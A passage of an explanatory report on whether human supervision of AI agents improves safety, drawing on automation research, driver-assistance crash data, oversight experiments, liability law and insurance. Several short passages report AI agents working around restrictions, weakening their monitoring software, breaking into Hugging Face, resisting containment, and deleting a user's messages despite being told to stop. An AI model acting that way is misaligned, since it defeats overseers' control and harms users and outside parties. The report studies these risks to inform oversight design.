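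Usage records miss many people who would like to delegate. When Shao and colleagues compared their survey with an early sample of Claude.ai conversations, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use. Those workers may not have known what AI could do, or their employers may not have provided it. So low use of agents in an occupation is weak evidence that its workers want to stay in charge, and heavy use may reflect an employer's instructions.

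### Shopping and personal agents

People have been slower to hand over shopping than programming, even though technology companies want agents to become the new way to shop (Bisaha and Ruwitch, 2026, *Should you trust new AI agents with your money and data?*). Online commerce made up no more than a few per cent of agents' actions on Anthropic's API, and some of that probably came from sellers. Johnston and colleagues summarise a study in which shopping was one of several early uses of a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, alongside work, study and travel. Anthropic, describing the same study, says productivity and learning tasks dominated.

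The decision rule can explain this even if shoppers have no special wish for control. Checking a basket before paying takes perhaps 15 seconds, and that time is worth 17 cents at $40 an hour. If an unsupervised agent orders the wrong $50 item once in 100 purchases and a check would prevent it, the check saves 50 cents on average. A sensible shopper would therefore keep the approval step even if k were zero. Shoppers also gain less from delegating than programmers do, because buying toothpaste takes two minutes and writing a program can take a day. For people who enjoy browsing, k is also above zero.

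People might want a different degree of autonomy for more complicated errands. A second Perplexity study, also summarised by Johnston and colleagues, compared the company's search product with its more autonomous agent, Computer, on matched tasks. The agent did much more of the work and finished sooner, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. Planning a family holiday takes hours of comparing flights, hotels and dates, so an agent that did it well would save far more time than one that bought toothpaste. A mistake would also be more serious, and many people would presumably want to see the plan before paying for it.

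In *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, Webster (2026) describes consumers as handing over control one step at a time, and says that experience with AI helps predict who is ready first. Programmers' use of auto-approve has risen gradually in a similar way. This pattern suggests that today's polls may understate what people will accept in a few years, as surveys about robotaxis seem to have done.

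OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps, spread quickly in early 2026. Users can connect it to their email, files and other accounts. Because they install it themselves, no single company can record how closely all of them supervise it, and its early users are probably even less typical than Claude Code's. Still, its popularity shows that some people will accept considerable risk for an assistant that acts on its own, even when no employer or default setting pushes them towards it.

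CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* points out that these agents become more capable as people give them more access. Users can therefore control an agent by limiting its access, without having to approve each action. Someone can let an agent read her calendar and draft her emails but never give it her bank details. She makes that decision once, so it takes almost no time, and it still limits the damage if she stops paying attention. The polls on money suggest that many people would like to set this limit. Demand for limits on access may therefore last longer than demand for approval prompts, though each limit also prevents the agent from doing some of the errands that would make it worth having.

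## Whether a person in control makes a system safer

People who read an agent's approval prompts or limit its access expect this to make them safer. In the decision rule, that protection is the difference between p_a, the AI's chance of failing alone, and p_s, its chance of failing under supervision. The difference depends on how many of the AI's mistakes a person notices in time to stop, and how many mistakes she adds. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem decades before AI agents existed, and their results are mostly discouraging.

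### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of what automation leaves to the human operator, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

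Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy out readings without taking them in. Approval fatigue among programmers is much the same problem.

An operator who takes over needs skill and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Skills fade without practice, as pilots' mental skills seem to have done. The picture takes time to build, so operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time, and the plant is probably already behaving strangely.

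If a machine decides better and faster than a person could, its operator can't follow the decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Later researchers named two of these failures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less because it has been reliable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that people's reliance on a machine also varies with their trust in it and their workload. People therefore tend to supervise a machine less well as it improves, because they see fewer mistakes and have more reason to expect the next result to be right.

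Suppose, for example, that an AI fails in 100 of every 1,000 jobs and its supervisor catches half of the failures, so 50 get through. A better version fails in only 10 jobs, but the supervisor now sees mistakes so rarely that she catches just one, and nine get through. The system is much safer, but only because the AI improved. The supervisor used to catch 50 failures and now catches one. The danger is that somebody will give the AI riskier work because a person is watching it.

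### Crash records

Cars with partial automation need a driver to supervise them. To see whether partial automation prevents crashes, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which is affiliated with IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles if they had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction.

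The pattern was similar for BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Collision warning and emergency braking reduced these claims by 13 per cent, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer claims. BMW's partial automation added no detectable benefit. The larger reduction may not be due to cruise control, because BMW paired it with a better version of emergency braking.

Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that partial automation could not have prevented. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 US states, concentrating on motorways and on the types of crash that partial automation might prevent. The Nissan results looked impressive at first. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62 per cent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those with only collision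 warning and emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer. Cars with both ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention had 44 per cent fewer lane departure crashes.

But the apparent benefit was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely use ProPILOT Assist, so something else about these cars or their owners must have made the difference. Better headlights are one possible explanation. IIHS rated the Rogue's headlights as poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. The gap in crash rates was also widest in the dark. But better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 per cent, so they probably don't explain all of it. People who pay for the expensive version may also drive more carefully. Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departure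 crashes for the BMWs.

These records show which equipment a car had, but not whether it was switched on. If drivers used partial automation for a quarter of their motorway miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes on those miles, motorway crashes would fall by only 5 per cent, which is hard to detect. An increase of the same size would be equally hard to detect, so the studies don't rule out that partial automation causes some crashes.

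The result is similar for newer cars. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers model years 2015 to 2023. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, had equipment data on 98 million vehicles and crash reports from 16 states. The table shows how much each combination of features reduced crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

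| Lane equipment | All such crashes | Crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Departure warning only | No significant reduction | No significant reduction |
| Warning and lane keeping (corrects a drift) | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Lane centring made hardly any difference, though it is only one part of partial automation and PARTS lacked data on whether drivers were using it. Newer versions did not do detectably better than older ones, whereas emergency braking improved from preventing 44 per cent of the relevant rear-end crashes to preventing 53 per cent.

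*Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, a review that includes a new analysis of Tesla's data, however, concludes that every published crash study of partial automation points to lower risk. That could be true of comparisons with cars that have no safety features, because emergency braking alone would lower the risk. Comparisons also have to allow for the type of road. In 2021, interstate highways carried 26 per cent of US traffic but had 10 per cent of the crashes, so a crash was about a third as likely per mile there as on other roads. Drivers use partial automation mostly on such roads, which makes it look safer than it is. Cicchino cites an analysis by Goodall that adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and found a smaller difference between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

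Emergency braking and partial automation use many of the same sensors, but emergency braking watches for mistakes while a person drives, whereas partial automation steers while the person watches. Emergency braking has the better record, perhaps because machines don't get bored. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that the gains from emergency features add up as carmakers combine them. AI can be used in a similar way to emergency braking, for example when a programmer writes the code and an AI checks it for errors.

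### What supervising drivers do

Two month-long studies by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab recorded how drivers behave when they are supposed to be supervising a partial automation system. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist, which required them to keep their hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with Pilot Assist than without it.

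Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. In the first two groups, distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group had stronger warnings, but from the start its drivers were distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they had Pilot Assist on. This doesn't prove that the stronger warnings failed, because the third group was also recruited under different rules and trained differently, as Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rinse and repeat*. Its training stressed the benefits of the system, while the earlier groups heard more about the system's limits.

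The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot reminded them to pay attention if it detected no movement of the steering wheel. The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with it on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders became 26 per cent more frequent, but the number that escalated to louder alarms fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could look away and how small a nudge would silence the reminder. By the measure Tesla's software used, they had become better supervisors, even though they took their eyes off the road and both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the alerts than before.

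Changing the design might keep drivers more involved. Some systems switch off lane centring when the driver steers, while others stay on while she adjusts the car's position within the lane. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one type or the other. Each watched videos filmed from the driver's seat, including one in which a pickup truck with a trailer weaved in and out of the next lane.

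IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that owners of systems with shared steering were 48 per cent less likely than owners of systems without it to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when passing a weaving truck, and 40 per cent less likely when the truck drove steadily but close to the lane line. One plausible reason is that people hesitate to steer if they will then have to switch the system back on. However, these are stated preferences, and people who like to steer may have been more likely to buy cars with shared steering. Most owners of both types also believed that their system shared the steering, so any effect of the design would have to occur without their understanding it.

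Shared steering is not enough to prevent serious failures. Ford's BlueCruise has it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered just before impact in either crash. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. The driver-monitoring camera missed glances away from the road, and the software could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Ford also let drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set a cruising speed up to 20 miles per hour above the limit.

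Two crashes are too few to establish whether BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but they illustrate how its risks can fall on people who aren't using it. All three people who died were in other cars, while the Ford drivers had minor injuries.

### Cars without a supervisor

Waymo's robotaxis have no human supervisor, yet they seem to be considerably safer than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a comparison of about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years, 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

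The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because self-driving companies had to report even trivial incidents to the government, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or occurred with the automation off. This left 736 crashes across all companies. Based on the damage, injuries and type of impact, the researchers kept only those they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. These made up about 22 per cent of the total and included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos.

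The result does not depend heavily on those judgements. If the researchers were too lenient and should have counted 50 per cent more Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 52 per cent lower than the human rate. The result varies more by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

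Bainbridge's argument gives a reason why removing the supervisor could make a system safer. A company that sells partial automation can leave the hardest situations to the driver. Without a driver, it has to automate those situations too, or make the car stop safely. Safety then doesn't depend on an inattentive person taking the wheel within a second. Waymo's remote staff can still help a stopped car, but they respond when the car requests help, so they don't need to watch every trip for a rare failure.

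However, Waymo's record does not isolate the effect of supervision, because IIHS compared its cars with human drivers, not with identical cars under supervision. Waymo's cars also have expensive sensors and operate only under certain conditions. Their technology may be better than what ordinary drivers can buy.

### Why agents may be different

Driving a taxi within a few cities is a bounded task. The same situations recur, a crash is easy to recognise, and 50 million miles are enough to estimate how often crashes happen, though not deaths, which are much rarer. An AI agent may do several different kinds of job in a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions such a flexible system could take, and that testing long sequences costs far more than testing single answers. An agent can therefore make new kinds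 of errors, so a good record on past jobs is weaker evidence about the next job than it would be for a taxi.

Different companies' AI systems can also make the same errors, because many companies use the same few models. One flaw could affect all of them at once, and a second AI that reviews the work may have the same flaw. A human reviewer who makes more mistakes than the AI can still help if her mistakes are different. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because their errors tended to cancel out. These groups pooled several diagnoses, which is different from asking one tired doctor to approve an AI's conclusion.

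A third possibility is that an agent's harmful actions are deliberate, meaning that they serve a goal the agent is pursuing. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had taken unintended actions, including working around restrictions and weakening the software that monitored them. OpenAI suggested that some of this could be harmless persistence taken too far, but had no satisfying explanation. Unlike these agents, a taxi's software does not try to get past its safety checks. If an agent behaves worse when it can avoid being watched, its record under supervision will make it look safer than it is.

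All this strengthens the case for having somebody oversee agents, but it doesn't make people any better at the job.

### When adding a person helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the study is close to a general test of keeping a person in charge.

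The result depended mainly on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
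| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases, rather like the participants in Zurich who missed an algorithm's worst forecasts. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Combinations of people and AI did better when people created something, such as text or an image, than when they chose between fixed options, although the gain for creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

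As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where p_s is higher than p_a. But average accuracy is not the same as safety, because a supervisor who wrongly overrules 20 good decisions and stops one disaster lowers the average and may still be worth having. The experiments also rarely involved anything like an agent. In addition, a company can choose "the better of the two" only if it knows in advance which is better.

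### People supervising agents

Dissanayake and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence so far on whether people catch an agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which passed the checks, in the other two. In one silent defect, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

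People readily spotted the visible failures, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most people tried to check. The table shows how many of the 71 cases reached each stage.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
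| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. Five people produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

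Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though there were few people in either group. Experience of using agents made no detectable difference. Alertness seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

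In some ways this test was easier than real supervision. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so people had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent fails once in 100 jobs. On the other hand, nothing serious depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more in a high-stakes task.

People without technical training face a different difficulty, which is deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action separately blocked 60 per cent of these seven. When an AI reviewer handled the safe-looking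 actions and referred the rest to the person, people blocked 54 per cent.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 per cent of overreaching actions. People chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, so limits that had looked promising because users set them once still relied on repeated approvals. Not every approval was a mistake, since someone might reasonably welcome a call to confirm her flight. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling clearly did not depend on how many such actions went ahead.

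Better displays have not solved the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record a web-browsing agent shows its user so it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

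Supervision helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where agents used websites designed to manipulate people. People improved the results mainly by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But following the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time made them less aware of the manipulation. They could protect themselves without understanding the threat, but this meant abandoning some tasks.

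Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their real work.

### From nominal control to effective oversight

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five features that give a user control over an agent: a preview of the plan, confirmation of risky steps, a way to pause or take over, explanations of actions, and a preference for reversible actions. It recommends matching these controls to the stakes, so that browsing needs only a log while a bank transfer needs approval. This also saves the user's attention for important decisions.

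Software outside the agent has to enforce the limits. Yan describes a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, without anyone paying attention. But people seldom chose these rules, so a designer might make "never" the default for actions that few users need.

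Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and the difference between visible and silent defects supports her. A coding agent could list the requirements its tests do not cover, and a separate system could write tests for them. Explanations of how the agent reached its result seem less useful, since a plausible explanation can reassure people who should be checking the result.

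The timing of checks also matters, because early mistakes spread through later work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, confirming the agent's work at intermediate points reduced task time by 13.5 per cent compared with confirming it at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. The design that was easier to oversee was also faster and more popular, which is encouraging for the hopeful argument, although the result concerns speed, not safety. For failures that happen too fast for any check, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, or not building the system at all if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

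Supervisors also need practice and feedback. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, and thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators see so few failures. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes a related argument about AI. In the coding experiment, people fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing which of their earlier programs had failed. Some of the improvement may have come from general practice with the tasks, but their checks also became better targeted as well as more numerous.

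Companies also need to measure whether oversight works. Tesla's software counted nudges of the steering wheel, which didn't show whether drivers were paying attention, and counting approvals has the same flaw. A company could instead plant known errors in test jobs and record how many its reviewers catch. If each reviewer catches 39 per cent, two working independently would catch about 63 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because some defects are hard for everyone. In the coding experiment, people fixed the billing error 75 per cent of the time, but a defect in another task only 8 per cent of the time. A second approval would do very little to catch defects like that one.

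## Whether user demand decides what gets built

Good supervision costs money, because somebody has to train reviewers, plant test errors and give people time to check. Companies will pay for it if their customers insist or if failures would cost them more. The hopeful argument relies on customers insisting. But an agent's failures can harm people who never bought it, and the people who work with it often didn't choose it.

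### Harm to other people

In the starting case of the decision rule, a $20 check cuts the chance of a $500 failure from 3 to 1 per cent. That saves the programmer only $10 on average, so with k at zero she hands the job over. If each failure also costs other people $2,000, perhaps because the program sends them wrong bills, skipping the check adds an expected loss of 0.02 × $2,500, or $50. The $20 check would then be worthwhile overall. But only $10 of the $50 loss is hers, so she still hands the job over, which saves her a net $10 and costs other people an expected $40.

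If she had to pay a share s of the harm to others, she would supervise when

0.02 × (500 + 2,000 × s) > 20

This requires s to be above 0.25. If one victim in five makes a successful claim, her extra expected loss is $18, and she still leaves the agent unsupervised. A law can therefore make her pay for some of the harm without changing what she does. Even without liability, she would change her behavior if she cared about strangers' losses more than a quarter as much as her own.

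### Who pays under product liability law

The EU is about to make software companies pay for more of the harm their products cause. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer.

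The recitals of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which explain how to read the law, are unfavourable to companies that rely on users to catch mistakes. A warning alone does not make a defective product safe. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including a machine operator's lack of concentration. If they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, they remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a product cannot keep the logs that the law requires, courts should presume that it is defective.

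However, the people with the wrong bills would get nothing under these rules. The Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not pure economic loss or data used for work. A family could claim the cost of recovering photographs an agent deleted, but a small business could not claim for its customer records. Much of what agents do today involves code, money and business records, so other laws will have to deal with many of their failures.

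Where the Directive does apply, it changes the manufacturer's calculation, not the user's. If it covered the $2,000 loss, the manufacturer would expect to pay $60 for each unsupervised job (3 per cent of $2,000) and $20 for each supervised one. It could then charge $40 more for letting the agent run alone, and the programmer would supervise, because she gains only $10 by not doing so. The manufacturer might also find it cheaper to make the agent more reliable, which would protect the same people without taking up her time.

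Lawmakers disagree about whether the EU needs new AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act mostly sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong, and victims also need a way to recover their losses.

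### Insurance

A company that might have to pay for an agent's failures will usually want insurance, which can strengthen or remove its reason to supervise. Suppose the programmer is liable for the $2,000 and her insurer charges the same premium whether or not she supervises. Supervision again costs her $20 and prevents only $10 of extra loss to her, so she hands the job over. If the insurer instead charges $60 for an unsupervised job and $20 for a supervised one, skipping supervision costs her $40 more in premiums plus the $10 loss. She then bears the full $50, so she supervises.

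The insurer therefore has to know whether anyone is supervising the agent and whether that supervision prevents failures. Counting approvals would not be enough. If supervision reduced the failure rate only from 3 to 2.5 per cent, it would prevent $12.50 of expected harm at a cost of $20. The insurer would then do better to require automatic limits or a more reliable agent than to pay for that supervision.

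For now, many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks rather than price them. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business policies used to cover losses from AI because nothing in them ruled it out. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers apply to state regulators to use the ISO wording. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by August, 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force and no admitted (state-licensed) insurer sold replacement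 cover.

These exclusions do little to favour assistive AI. ISO defines generative AI as a system that can create content such as text, images or code, which covers writing assistants as well as autonomous agents. According to a summary by ISO's parent company, the exclusions also make no exception for work that a person has supervised. A company without cover has more reason to be careful, because it must pay for any harm itself. But a small company may be unable to pay, and losses beyond what it owns make no difference to it.

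Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. Lyons points out that one badly adjusted AI camera on a production line can pass thousands of defective items before anyone notices, and that insurers have few past losses to base premiums on. Twenty years ago they began excluding losses from hacking in much the same way, and then built a large market in separate cyber policies. Cyber insurers now commonly ask customers for security measures such as multi-factor login, so insurance can change how companies behave once insurers know which measures to ask for.

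AI insurance may develop in the same direction. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million and wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that did this would have its own record of what the agents did and would lose money if its monitoring failed. It would still have to recognise bad actions, which is hardest when the work looks correct.

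### Employers and their competitors

An employer who buys the agent does not share k, the value the programmer places on being in charge of a job. Suppose k is $15. If the programmer were paying, she would supervise the agent, because the $10 extra loss from letting it run plus her $15 exceeds the $20 cost of supervising. Her employer weighs only the $10 loss against the $20 cost, and so tells her to let the agent run.

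The programmer could offer to take slightly lower pay in return for staying in charge, as Aghion and Tirole's theory allows. This is much harder if the employer is buying AI to save labour. Suppose assistive AI reduces a four-hour job to two hours, while an agent needs only half an hour of checking. At $40 an hour, the labour costs $80 with the assistant and $20 with the agent. To make the assistant equally cheap, the programmer would have to work for $10 an hour. No control premium that economists have measured is large enough to justify that pay cut. An employer who needs fewer programmers also has less reason to fear that she will leave.

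Workers can still bargain through a union, as pilots do. They also know where an agent makes mistakes. An employer who dismisses their complaints as a dislike of losing control may be ignoring a warning about p_a.

Competition limits how generous an employer can be. Imagine two firms that sell the programmer's job at cost, one with supervision and one without.

| Expected cost of one job | Firm that supervises | Firm that does not |
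|---|---|---|
| Supervision | $20 | $0 |
| The firm's own losses from failures | $5 | $15 |
| **Price if the firm pays only its own losses** | **$25** | **$15** |
| Harm to other people | $20 | $60 |
| **Price if the firm also pays for that harm** | **$45** | **$75** |

Without liability, the careless firm can charge 40 per cent less, and the careful one loses customers unless it stops supervising. With full liability, the careless firm has to charge two-thirds more. Competition therefore discourages supervision only when other people bear the cost of failures.

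Even if firms were fully liable for the harm their agents cause, some customers would still choose unsupervised agents. If checking takes half an hour and the delay costs a customer more than $30, she will choose the firm with the unsupervised agent and accept the higher price. That may be reasonable when liability covers all the harm. It is more worrying when the harm is too large for any firm to pay for, or when nobody can trace it to the agent.

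AI developers face the same pressure, with far more money at stake. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even when that is expensive. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors. This may help explain why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

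### Models that no customer chooses

Customers have the least influence over the models that developers keep for themselves. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But unreleased models have also produced public results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

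When a developer uses its own agents, it also decides how closely to watch them. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on agents far more heavily than the companies' customers do. A developer has an unusually strong reason to save time, because faster research can put it ahead of its rivals. If something goes wrong, outsiders may be harmed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could not have prevented this by choosing a more controllable product, because OpenAI was running the agents.

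Product liability may not cover such cases either, since the EU Directive applies to products a company has put on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who is responsible when agents cause harm during testing or before commercial release. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. Stanciuc adds that Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

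Some people in the industry have discussed reserving future frontier models for internal use and giving outsiders access only through products for fields such as science or business. That might keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but customers would buy the results of an agent's work without seeing how anyone supervised it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

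Customers still have some indirect influence, because their payments fund the research and a serious accident could drive them away. But they can only react to what they hear about, and a developer can more easily keep quiet about an internal failure than about a product that breaks in front of its users.

### What customers do ask for

Many failures are expensive for the company that uses the agent, so it has a selfish reason to want a system it can oversee. A company whose agent sends a thousand wrong bills has to correct them, answer complaints and perhaps refund the money. It then bears some of the strangers' $2,000 loss itself, through lost business. A company with a reputation to protect will therefore supervise its agent more than in the simple example.

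Products already reflect this demand to some extent. GitHub's agent, for example, keeps session logs and works on disposable branches. Such features also help people other than the customer, but not equally.

| Feature | What the customer gains | What other people gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Protection against large, unwanted purchases | Very little |
| Undo | Recovery of its own files and data | Little if the agent has already sent them something |
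| Log | A way to find the cause of a failure | Evidence for a claim, if a court lets them see it |
| Stop button | A way to end a failure that someone notices | The same, if the customer has a reason to press it |

A spending limit and a log may cost a developer about the same to build, but only the log is much help to an injured stranger. Customer requests are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to which safety features a product needs.

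Making supervision faster may do more for strangers than a stronger wish for control among users. The programmer's time is worth $40 an hour, so she will spend up to 15 minutes checking to avoid $10 of extra loss. If better tests and logs let her do the same check in ten minutes, she will do it out of self-interest, and other people will benefit without a lawsuit or a regulation. Counting everyone's losses, up to 75 minutes of checking would be worthwhile, but she has no financial reason to spend more than 15.

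Third parties sometimes restrict AI agents even when users want them. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, because of the security risks. ActuIA adds that, according to the bank, customers who share their login details with an agent will bear any financial losses. The bank has its own money and reputation to protect. It may also benefit from keeping other companies' financial products away from its customers, so its decision can't be treated purely as evidence about safety.

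### European rules on human oversight

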